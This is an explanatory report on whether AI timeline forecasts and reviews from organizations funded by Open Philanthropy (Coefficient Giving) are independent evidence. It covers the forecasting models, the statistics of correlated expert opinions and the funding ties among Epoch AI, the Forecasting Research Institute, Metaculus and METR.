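# Whether AI timeline forecasts and reviews from a few philanthropically funded organizations count as independent evidence

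## Which forecasts and reviews are in question, and who produced them?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some very advanced level, usually given as a set of probabilities by year or as a single middle date. A handful of organizations have produced most of the detailed timelines published since 2016, and largely the same organizations have written the reviews that compare them. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has funded many of these organizations. Several grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. This report uses "the network" as a neutral label for these organizations and their funders, staff and co-authors.

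### Terms and arithmetic

Most of the forecasts concern transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, defined this in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He kept the term loose on purpose, so a system that only sped up scientific research could qualify, even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities. Other forecasters prefer the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can.

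The median of a timeline is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Forecasts with similar medians can imply quite different chances of an earlier arrival. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI progress, users of the prediction website Metaculus had a median of 2039 in October 2022, and the Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra had a median of 2040. But the Metaculus users put the chance of arrival by 2030 at 29%, about twice Cotra's figure.

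Some timelines are judgments in which a person or group weighs whatever seems relevant and states a probability. Others come from a timeline model, an explicit calculation that turns stated inputs into dates. Epoch AI divides these models into two kinds. Outside-view models use base rates, such as how often ambitious research fields reach their goals, rather than details of how AI works. Inside-view models use detailed evidence about AI itself, especially about training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a system.

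A compute-based model estimates a date for transformative AI by calculating when the compute available for training will reach the amount required. GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). In a simplified example, transformative AI needs 10^35 operations, a trillion times as many. The compute available for the largest training run, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, grows 3.6-fold every year, the rate Alexander finds in the early models. The gap then closes after t years, where 3.6^t = 10^12, so t is about 21.6 and the date is about 2042. At 10.7-fold, the rate Alexander takes from later Epoch AI data, t drops to 11.7 and the date to about 2032. Real models replace each of these single numbers with a range or a changing trend, so they produce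 a spread of dates, but they use the same basic calculation.

### From a blog post to a set of models, 2016–2023

In his 2016 post, Karnofsky estimated without a model that the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was at least 10%. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would leave it at 1% or more. He had looked at expert surveys and trends in computing power but found little useful evidence in either. His view rested mainly on a large number of undocumented conversations, many of them with three fairly junior AI researchers who were his friends, and he said he did not expect the post to convince outsiders.

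Four years later, Cotra supplied the model in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into producing one. She used six answers, which she called anchors, because there is no single answer. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”* (2022) gives the figures. The lowest anchor, about 10^28 operations, is Cotra's translation of the computation a child's brain performs while growing to age 32. The highest, about 10^41, is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. The other four fall in between. Three are estimates for training a neural network that runs on as much computation as the brain, and one takes the network's number of adjustable parameters from the size of the human genome. Cotra spread 90% of her confidence over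 the six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. She then projected when a developer could afford each amount of computation, with spending on a single training run capped at 1% of the largest national economy. Her median forecast was about 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

Cotra described the work as unfinished and said it did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. When she released it in the forum post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she asked readers not to share its key charts on social media. Well over a hundred later posts and comments link to that post. People soon called the model "bio anchors", and it became the usual starting point for discussion.

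In 2021 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, approached the question from the outside. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and who has since heard only how much effort went into the research each year and that AGI had not arrived. What should that person expect? Treat every year as a trial. If the chance of success in the very first year was 1/N, and n years have failed, then in a simple version of Davidson's framework the chance that the next m years fail too is

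(n + N − 1) / (n + m + N − 1).

Laplace's rule of succession, the standard formula for such problems, amounts to setting N to 2. With 64 failed years up to 2020 and 16 more to 2036, the chance of continued failure is 65/81, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 20%. Davidson rejected this because it assumes even odds of building AGI in the first year of trying. With N at 300, the chance of continued failure is 363/379 and the probability of AGI falls to 4%. That probability is higher if one counts researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar years, because both have grown quickly. His weighted average was about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He chose 2036 partly so that readers could compare his figure with Karnofsky's from 2016.

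The same year, Karnofsky published *AI Timelines*, a synthesis (a review that compares or combines several forecasts) for a general audience, on his blog Cold Takes. He had already summarized bio anchors there for laypeople in *Forecasting transformative AI*, where he called bio anchors the forecast he found most informative. *AI Timelines* considered it alongside a survey of AI researchers, the semi-informative priors and several reports on economic growth and past predictions. Karnofsky concluded that the chance of transformative AI was more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He disclosed that he was co-chief executive of the organization behind many of the reports.

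Epoch AI's January 2023 literature review was more systematic and covered five models and five judgment-based forecasts. The models were Cotra's, Davidson's and three that are less well known. Of those three, one extrapolated the pace of past insights in AI, one estimated when engineers could emulate a whole human brain, and one used the spacing of earlier economic revolutions. The judgment-based forecasts came from Cotra, Karnofsky, Metaculus, eight members of Samotsvety (a team of forecasters with strong records in prediction contests), and a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies trends in AI. AI Impacts invited 4,271 published machine-learning researchers to take the survey, and 738 replied. Epoch AI staff weighted each model and forecast by how much they trusted it, and they gave bio anchors the most weight among the models.

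That same month Davidson published *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, an extension of bio anchors that estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate a fifth of the world's cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. In his model, progress in chips and algorithms depends on how much developers spend on research, and AI systems that can do part of that research speed up the rest. According to Alexander, the extension moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Epoch AI reports in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* that it wrote the code and ran the simulations. Davidson later joined Forethought, which researches how society should prepare for very rapid AI progress.

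### Reviews and models since 2025

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, published a review of expert forecasts by Benjamin Todd, originally titled *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (Todd, 2025). *Shrinking AGI timelines*, as it is now called, compares five groups: heads of AI companies, published AI researchers, Metaculus users, Samotsvety, and 33 superforecasters, who are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The superforecasters had taken part in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict and often compares specialists with generalists. Todd concluded that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion and that none of the groups was especially reliable.

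A month later the AI Futures Project, a small organization headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released a detailed scenario. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, describes AI systems overtaking human programmers during 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) wrote the quantitative part, *Timelines Forecast*, with FutureSearch, a forecasting company. The scenario's date was earlier than the forecasters' own medians, which were 2028, 2030 and 2033 in the version posted as *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*. FutureSearch gave the 2033 median, and expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to slow progress.

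AI Futures Project released the successor, *AI Futures Model* (2025), in December. It put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the group now expected less of a speed-up from AI systems that can do only some of the research. The model has 33 adjustable parameters. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, responded with *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which presents a model with eight parameters and a median date of late 2032.

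No single synthesis has replaced Epoch AI's review. 80,000 Hours updated its page with Metaculus figures from February 2026, when users gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters in waves. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that the share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome for AI rose from 38% in the first wave to 53% in the eighth. Epoch AI has turned to narrower questions. Its running list of forecasting work, *The future of AI*, includes a January 2026 newsletter with scores for forecasters' predictions about 2025 and an April report on whether AI progress has accelerated.

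Anyone who compares these dates has to watch what they are dates of.

| Forecast | Event that it dates |
|---|---|
| Cotra, bio anchors | A developer can afford to train a model whose copies would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did |
| Davidson, semi-informative priors | Programs do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money |
| Davidson, takeoff model | AI can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional |
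| AI researchers, in 80,000 Hours | AI does every task better or more cheaply than humans |
| Metaculus, in 80,000 Hours | A system meets four conditions, one of which involves robotics |
| Samotsvety, in Epoch AI | A system passes a hard Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts |
| Lifland and Jurkovic | AI outdoes the best engineers at a leading AI company |
| METR | AI does more than 99% of AI research and development |

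An AI that outperforms every programmer might arrive years before one that can also do the work of a plumber or a surgeon. Timelines therefore appear to have shortened since 2020, and to disagree with each other, partly because the forecasts predict different milestones.

### Who relies on the reviews

Cotra's report runs to more than 200 pages. Epoch AI guessed in 2022 that few people had read it in full, but added that, anecdotally, the report's results had already informed work on AI governance. The syntheses serve people who want to use such results without reading the full reports. Epoch AI wrote its 2023 review for readers who find the individual models daunting, and Todd began his by writing as a non-expert looking for someone to trust. His review is on a website that people use to choose careers. Karnofsky's essay had a more direct use, since it drew on reports that Open Philanthropy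 had commissioned to inform its grants.

AI 2027 reached policy and news audiences quickly. Within two weeks, its lead authors were discussing it on a podcast for lawyers and policy specialists (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*). By January 2026, the press was covering revisions to the forecast closely enough that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct misunderstandings in the news reports. These examples don't show how many officials or journalists read a summary but not the model behind it. Those who do are trusting the reviewer's choice of which forecasts to include and how much weight to give each.

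Critics think this trust is misplaced. The forum post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of …* warned effective altruists of an "echo chamber" that favors earlier dates than most AI researchers give. Alexander, by contrast, thinks the headline date in bio anchors was about twenty years too late. Karnofsky agreed in 2021 that the discussion was "small, homogeneous and insular", but he saw no reason to wait for a larger field before acting, and he noted that outside machine-learning researchers, economists and philosophers had reviewed the main reports. Defenders also point out how much the models' results differ, from Davidson's 20% chance by 2100 to medians in the early 2030s. The two sides disagree about how much agreement among several of these works adds to the evidence from one.

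## What makes forecasts independent, and what is lost when they are not?

A second forecast that agrees with the first adds evidence only if it could have come out differently had the first been wrong. In *Belief Dependence*, Zach Barnett illustrates this with a logic exam. A student who can't solve a problem peeks at the answers of three equally capable classmates. Anna has written "not p", while Beth and Chad have written "p". The two-to-one majority looks like a good reason to write "p" unless Chad copied from Beth. If he did, the student has only two opinions to go on, and they cancel out.

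Independent forecasters can still agree often. Suppose Beth and Chad each get five questions in six right. They must then agree on at least two-thirds of the questions, even if they sit in separate rooms, because both are usually right. Barnett therefore defines independence relative to the truth. Beth's and Chad's opinions about a claim p are independent if learning Beth's answer doesn't change the probability that Chad gives the same one, both given that p is true and given that p is false. This definition allows for agreement that comes from tracking the same truth, but it rules out correlated error, the tendency of several forecasts to be wrong in the same direction for the same reason.

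If p and not-p start out equally likely, Beth's answer alone makes p 83% likely. Chad's agreement raises that to 96% if he reached his answer independently, but leaves it at 83% if he copied hers.

Ten timelines with medians in the early 2030s might agree because the early 2030s are about right, or because all ten rely on the same mistaken growth rate for training compute, and readers can't tell which from the dates alone.

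### Four kinds of dependence

Forecasters' errors can become correlated through shared data, shared assumptions, deference and shared incentives.

Shared data is hard to avoid in any field where the evidence is public. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model an expert's opinion as a weighted average of the available clues plus some random error, and work out how closely two such opinions will match. The match depends largely on how correlated the clues are. If the clues always move together, experts who weigh them in completely different ways still reach the same view, apart from the random error. So two forecasters could disagree about whether computing power or research spending matters more and still predict nearly the same date, because both have grown together.

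People who have never met can still make the same errors if they share assumptions. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. One woman, Dawn, uses the chicken's head movements instead, and her method is also right 90% of the time. If the millions call a chicken male and Dawn calls it female, the odds are even, because everyone who uses the strut method will reach the same answer, even without copying anyone. Compute-based timelines could have a similar problem. If several groups wrongly assume that enough training compute will produce transformative AI, their forecasts will all tend to be too early, however carefully each group collected its data.

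Deference means adopting a forecast because a trusted person holds it, without checking the reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The agreement of a thousand such followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Deference can be sensible, since few people have time to check a 200-page report, but it becomes a problem when a third person counts the report and a reader who trusted it as two independent opinions.

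Shared incentives can push forecasters in the same direction even if they use different data and have never read each other's work. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defense lawyers regularly hire, and who therefore has a financial stake in his conclusions. That stake can distort his opinion even if he is sincere. Approval from colleagues may have a similar effect. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) presents a model in which scientists prefer, other things equal, to act as their neighbors do. This preference generally makes it harder for the community to reach an accurate consensus, and in some cases splits it into lasting camps. A funder could also make a field lean one way without pressuring anyone, by supporting people who already lean that way.

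Removing pressure and deference would leave the other two kinds of dependence in place. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) distinguishes experts who decide autonomously from experts who have different perspectives. A forecaster who works alone and answers to nobody, but uses everyone else's data and method, is independent only in the first sense.

### What ten correlated forecasts are worth

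The cost of correlated error is easy to calculate in a simple case. Take n forecasts of the same date. Each has an error that averages zero and has variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasts have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Averaging divides the sum by n, and so divides its variance by n²:

variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

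When r is zero this is σ²/n, the familiar result that the average of many independent forecasts is very precise. To find how many independent forecasts would do as well as the n correlated ones, set the expression equal to σ²/k and solve for k:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This is the effective number of forecasts. Broomell and Budescu credit the formula to Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

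| Forecasts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

With r at 0.3, ten forecasts are worth 2.7 independent ones. With r at 0.6, they are worth about 1.6, and another ninety would add almost nothing. No number of forecasts can be worth more than 1/r independent ones. Clemen and Winkler call such upper bounds "remarkably low". The formula assumes that all the forecasts are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated, which is unlikely in a real group that includes close colleagues. But the general result doesn't need those assumptions. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, also finds that a set of dependent experts is worth no more than an equal number of independent ones, and often fewer.

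Broomell and Budescu report an earlier finding by Hogarth that an additional expert helps more by lowering the group's average correlation than by having the best individual record. A forecaster who is somewhat less accurate but makes different mistakes may therefore be the better addition. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, find that adding experts and adding methods can both improve accuracy, with diminishing returns to each.

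Correlation also makes a group of forecasts look more precise than it is. Suppose ten forecasts each have a typical error (a standard deviation) of 10 years, and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.6. Because the forecasts share much of their error, they will differ from each other with a standard deviation of only about 6.3 years. A reader who assumes independence would divide this by the square root of ten and conclude that the average has a typical error of about 2 years, when it is actually 8 years.

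A bias that all the forecasters share is worse still, because averaging more forecasts does not reduce it. Each forecast's error is b + u, where b is the shared bias and u is the forecaster's own error. If b makes every forecast 10 years too late, and the forecasters' own errors are independent with a standard deviation of 8 years, the typical error of a single forecast is 12.8 years. For the average of ten forecasts it is 10.3 years, and for the average of a million it is 10. The spread of the forecasts reflects the size of u but not of b, so a tight cluster of dates is not evidence against a shared bias in either direction.

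### Counting one report twice

The same problem arises when a reader updates a probability. Suppose a reader thinks transformative AI has a 25% chance of arriving early, or odds of 1 to 3. A report then supports early arrival, and the reader judges that such a report is three times as likely to do so if AI will arrive early as if it won't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three, to 3 to 3, or 50%.

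Now a second report reaches the same conclusion. If it is independent of the first and equally reliable, the odds triple again to 9 to 3, and the probability rises to 75%. If the second report copied its conclusion from the first, it would have agreed whether or not the first was right, so the odds don't change and the probability stays at 50%. A reader who mistakes the copy for independent work ends up 25 percentage points too confident.

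Many real cases will fall between independence and copying. Suppose an independent report favors early arrival 60% of the time if early arrival is true and 20% of the time if it is false, the same 3 to 1 ratio. The second team has a 50% chance of copying the first report and otherwise does its own work. If the first report favored early arrival, the second will agree 80% of the time if early arrival is true and 60% of the time if it is false. That ratio is only 4 to 3, so the second report raises the probability from 50% to about 57%.

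Syntheses can also lead to double counting. In a variation on the exam, Barnett has Dawn ask three reliable friends, who have worked independently, and adopt the most popular answer. Dawn may well be more reliable than any of the three, but someone who already knows their answers learns nothing from hers. Likewise, a review that averages two reports gives a reader who has already counted both no new reason to believe them. If that reader treats the two reports and the review as three independent sources, the odds become 27 to 3 and the probability 90%. If the second report was a copy of the first, the probability should be 50%.

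A review can still add evidence by finding mistakes or by judging which models deserve trust. Epoch AI's 2023 review includes such a judgment, because Epoch staff weighted the models. A reader who has already counted the models should count that judgment as new evidence but should not count the models again.

### Can a follower's agreement count for anything?

Goldman gives the general rule behind these examples. Let H be a hypothesis, X the fact that one expert believes it, and Y the fact that a second expert does too. The strength of the two opinions together is

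[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The left-hand bracket is the weight of the first expert's opinion alone, and the right-hand bracket is what the second expert's agreement adds. A blind follower is certain to agree with the first expert, whether that expert is right or wrong, so the right-hand bracket is 1 divided by 1 and adds nothing. Someone who agrees 80% of the time in both cases also contributes a factor of 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add anything, the second expert must be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

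Goldman sees two ways that could happen. The second expert could bypass the first entirely, for example by running a separate experiment. Or the second could listen to the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first had missed, and accept the conclusion only after answering them. He thinks scientists who criticize each other's work may deserve a presumption of partial independence. But he denies that a novice must always side with the larger group when experts disagree. He would not tell a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

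Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle that a dependent opinion adds nothing, and says that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of a later book by Coady, explains Coady's alternative, which relies on meta-expertise, the ability to recognize who the experts are. Climate scientists are well placed to judge which of their colleagues to believe. Even if most of them simply accepted what a few colleagues had found about human-caused warming, their choice to believe those colleagues and not the dissenters would be evidence.

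Alexandra finds this persuasive for scientists but disagrees when Coady extends a similar argument to rumors. Coady holds that a rumor usually becomes more credible as it spreads, because each person who passes it on has first judged it plausible. Alexandra replies that members of a group may find a false claim plausible because it fits other false beliefs they share. This objection seems to apply to timelines. If people trust a forecaster partly because the forecaster's assumptions sound sensible, and they already share those assumptions, their trust is weak evidence that the assumptions are true.

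In 2013, Jennifer Lackey argued against the principle by examining how one person comes to depend on another. According to Barnett, who quotes her at length, she calls dependence autonomous when the follower critically assesses the source's reliability and watches for reasons to doubt it. An autonomous follower has checked either the answer or the person who gave it, so their agreement counts for something. Lackey grants that mere parroting adds nothing, but she attributes this to the parroting person's irrationality and sees no need for a special rule about dependence. She also thinks that partly dependent opinions can still add support. To explain her view, Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, use the example of two experts who separately read the same new book and both come to accept its claim. A novice has more reason to believe the claim after hearing from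 both, because each has applied their own expertise to the book.

Barnett uses the chicken-sexers to argue that irrationality can't be the whole explanation. They are perfectly rational and don't copy from anyone, yet millions of their opinions count as only one. In his own account, the value of a second opinion depends on how predictable its agreement with the first was. It adds nothing if an observer could have been certain of the agreement in advance, but it may add something if disagreement was possible. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer but has a 50% chance of catching a mistake, and never changes a correct answer. Beth is right five times in six, so the odds in favor of her answer are 5 to 1. Chad's agreement is twice as likely if she is right as if she is wrong, which raises the odds to 10 to 1, or 91%. This is about midway between the 83% for pure copying and the 96% for independent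 work.

Barnett also responds to the case in which Chad checks only that Beth is reliable. If an observer already knows that Chad vetted Beth and approved, that approval is the evidence, and it would be worth just as much if Chad missed the exam.

These philosophers disagree less in practice than in theory. None would give extra weight to a person known to repeat a forecast blindly, and none would dismiss a reviewer who had a chance of catching a serious error and found none. Lackey and Coady are right that an opinion can have value even if it depends on a source, but their examples work because the follower adds some checking or judgment, which is what Goldman's right-hand bracket measures. For timelines, how likely a forecaster was to notice if someone else's model was wrong matters more than whether the forecaster started from that model.

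### Should forecasters talk to each other less?

If contact between researchers makes their errors more alike, it might help to keep them apart. The best-known formal support for this idea comes from Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. In its introductory example, four medical researchers compare an established treatment with a new one, which is in fact better. They put the chance that the new treatment is superior at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, and each works on the treatment they favor, so only the two optimists test the new one. By bad luck, both get results that count slightly against it. After all four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher is down to 46%. All four now work on the old treatment, which gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never learn that the new one is better. Had the most optimistic researcher seen only her own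 result, she would still have been at 56% and would have run another trial.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. The researchers either formed a ring, where each saw only their two neighbors' results, or all saw everyone's results. The ring was more likely to settle on the better treatment, but it took much longer. Bad results in the ring reached only a researcher's two neighbors, so somebody usually kept testing the new treatment long enough to find that it was better.

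Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that limited communication helped only when there were few researchers, little data per round and a very small difference to detect. Zollman had compared treatments with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points once the better treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%, but the connected group needed 20 rounds on average and the ring 1,977. Rosenstock and colleagues add that in another model, where biased agents try to sway the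 community, better-connected groups did better.

AI forecasting has few researchers and little decisive data, so it may fall in the narrow range where Zollman's effect occurs, but the mechanism doesn't fit well. The medical researchers settle on the wrong treatment because their beliefs determine which experiments anyone runs. Zollman notes that passive observers could still receive evidence about a treatment they had abandoned. Forecasters are mostly passive observers, since AI companies will keep training models whatever date the forecasters agree on. The closest parallel would be forecasters dropping a whole way of modeling timelines too soon. That risk is worth guarding against, but it doesn't justify withholding criticism and data from colleagues. Forecasters can keep much of the benefit of isolation by writing down their estimates before they compare them.

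### What it would take to measure dependence in AI timelines

The effective-number formula needs a value for r, the correlation between forecasters' errors, which can't be calculated from the published timelines. Estimating it requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Transformative AI is a single event, so each forecaster will have only one error, which can't be measured until the event happens. The best substitute is probably to have the same people answer a long series of shorter-range questions, such as next year's benchmark scores or the price of computing power. Even then, forecasters whose errors are only weakly correlated over one year might share a large error over twenty.

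It would be a mistake to estimate the correlation in the formula from how similar the forecasts are, because accurate experts ought to give similar judgments. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 between experts' judgments in economic modeling, which would reduce ten experts to little more than one if put into the formula. Comparing the timelines would also require converting them to a common milestone first.

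Shared data and assumptions are easier to examine. One can list each model's inputs, trace their sources, and change them one at a time to see how far the forecast date moves. A shared input does little harm if it hardly affects the result, but the growth rate of effective training compute can move the date by a decade, which exposes every model that uses it to the same ten-year error.

To judge how much forecasters and reviewers defer to others, it helps to know what forecasters believed before they saw the influential estimates, and how often reviewers who checked a model ended up disagreeing with it. Researchers could study the effect of incentives by comparing people who had similar evidence but different funders and employers, and by recording what happened to those who dissented. They can't estimate the correlation r precisely, but even a rough range would be informative, because ten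 forecasts are equivalent to about five independent ones when r is 0.1 and to fewer than two when r is 0.6. To detect a bias shared by everyone in the network, they would need forecasts from people outside it, or the outcome itself.

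## How are the organizations linked by money and people?

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its employees wrote bio anchors, the semi-informative priors and the takeoff model. It is also by far the largest donor to Epoch AI, which reviewed or helped build all three. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI", a category much wider than forecasting. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's primary funder.

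Shared staff are a second link, because people take their assumptions with them from one employer to the next.

### Epoch AI's donors

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. The stated amounts total about $50.1 million, of which Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million (96%) in nine gifts.

| Donor | Dates | Stated amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | June 2022 to October 2026 | $47,845,707 |
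| Survival and Flourishing Fund | May and October 2026 | $646,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | January 2025 | $600,000 |
| Likith Govindaiah | January 2025 | $400,000 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | January 2025 | $200,000 |
| Sentinel Bio | September 2024 and September 2025 | $165,000 |
| Carl Shulman | March 2023 | $100,000 |
| Girish Sastry | December 2025 | $100,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | December 2025 | Not stated |

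A single gift of $22.7 million in October 2026 makes up nearly half of Coefficient Giving's total donations to Epoch. Without that month's donations, Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's donations would still be 93%. It set aside about $3.4 million for particular purposes, chiefly a public tracker of data centers, and gave the rest as general support, which leaves Epoch free to choose its projects. However, most of Epoch's budget would be at risk if Coefficient Giving stopped donating.

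The 96% overstates Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's whole income because it covers only stated donations. It leaves out small gifts, the Schmidt Sciences grant and paid work. Since 2024 Epoch has carried out projects for or with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, the EU AI Office and the British technology ministry, and investors such as Bridgewater Associates and Sequoia Capital. Epoch lists no prices for these projects, but it says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations. Even if "most" means barely more than half, Coefficient Giving probably supplies close to half of Epoch's income.

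When Epoch published its review of timeline models in January 2023, it had received only one of the listed gifts, $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2022. The other $45.9 million came later, so Epoch's staff didn't yet have it when they decided how much to trust each model. But Open Philanthropy was then the only large donor on the list, and the review covered models by two Open Philanthropy researchers and a forecast by Karnofsky, who helped run the organization. Davidson was also one of Epoch's two advisers when it launched in 2022. Epoch was therefore reviewing the work of its main donor and of one of its own advisers. The next gifts came soon after the review, with $188,558 in February 2023 and $6.9 million in April, but this sequence doesn't show that the review earned Epoch the money. Whether funding affected any conclusions is a separate question.

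A grant list from Open Philanthropy broadly matches Epoch's records. It includes the same $4,132,488 for general support that Epoch reports, although it labels the grant 2025 and Epoch dates it to April 2024. The list also includes $3.6 million for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study AI trends and impacts, so university research on AI can have the same funder as Epoch's.

### The other forecasters and reviewers

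The Forecasting Research Institute has received at least $17.8 million from the same source, most of it in two rounds that each covered three years. The first round was $6.3 million in December 2022, according to *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records the second, $10.1 million in February 2025.

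Two smaller awards bear more directly on AI timelines. Open Philanthropy gave $1.07 million for a panel of AI experts who forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects. It also awarded a $75,000 prize for the institute's write-up of its 2022 tournament, the source of the superforecasters in Todd's review for 80,000 Hours. The forecasters in both projects are mostly outsiders, but neither project is a fully independent check on the network's forecasts, because the institute chose the questions, recruited the participants and reported the answers, and it depends at least partly on the network's largest funder.

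The institute also does work for that funder. In a reply to the forum post *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, its chief executive wrote that it had completed commissioned research to inform Coefficient Giving's grants. He added that the 2022 tournament had partly inspired a Coefficient Giving call for better AI benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do). The tournament's forecasters had expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Forecasters can therefore influence funders too, which people often overlook.

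Metaculus, whose median forecast appears in nearly every synthesis of AI timelines, has received several grants from Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2026), an online copy of entries in the grants database, lists $5.5 million in May 2022. Open Philanthropy reports a grant of $2.75 million for the same platform and another of $532,400 for tournaments that compare AI systems with human forecasters. If the two platform grants are separate, the total is about $8.8 million.

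The tournament money came through a call for projects that test AI agents on realistic tasks, as did $100,000 that Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute to help build a forecasting benchmark. Cotra appears to have run the program behind that call. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Ajeya Cotra*, she had recently finished a $25 million funding program on benchmarks for AI agents. If it was the same program, she was giving grants to two organizations whose forecasts readers routinely compare with hers.

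Open Philanthropy has also supported 80,000 Hours and AI Impacts for years. But it is hard to judge how much any of these groups depends on the grants it receives without knowing its total income. Ten million dollars could be nearly all of one organization's budget and a small part of another's.

METR is the clearest case of an organization that doesn't rely on Coefficient Giving. Its first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, which brings together donors to back ambitious charitable projects. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) says the money would pay for ways to test how well AI systems act on their own. The donors METR now names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute, but not Coefficient Giving. The list is incomplete,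 so it doesn't rule out past or indirect contributions from Coefficient Giving, but it shows a much broader funding base than Epoch's.

METR still shares some smaller donors with Epoch, including Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to reduce large-scale risks. METR received $548,000 through the fund in 2025, including matching funds, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who has also given to Epoch directly. Tallinn and the fund together account for about 2.5% of Epoch's stated donations, so they diversify its funding somewhat but could hardly replace its main donor.

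### How much money has gone into forecasting?

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Its author, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold, considers the money largely wasted because forecasting has become part of the movement's culture without clearly improving its decisions. When asked about the figures, the author said they came from adding up entries in the funder's grant spreadsheets.

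Parts of the estimate are doubtful. The post said that the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, had received millions, but the centre's head replied that it had not and that it earned most of its money from clients. The author agreed to correct this. The post also says that the Forecasting Research Institute received tens of millions of dollars, while the awards listed here come to $17.8 million. Including funding for Metaculus and a $550,000 Open Philanthropy grant to Sage, which makes forecasting software, brings the total to about $27 million.

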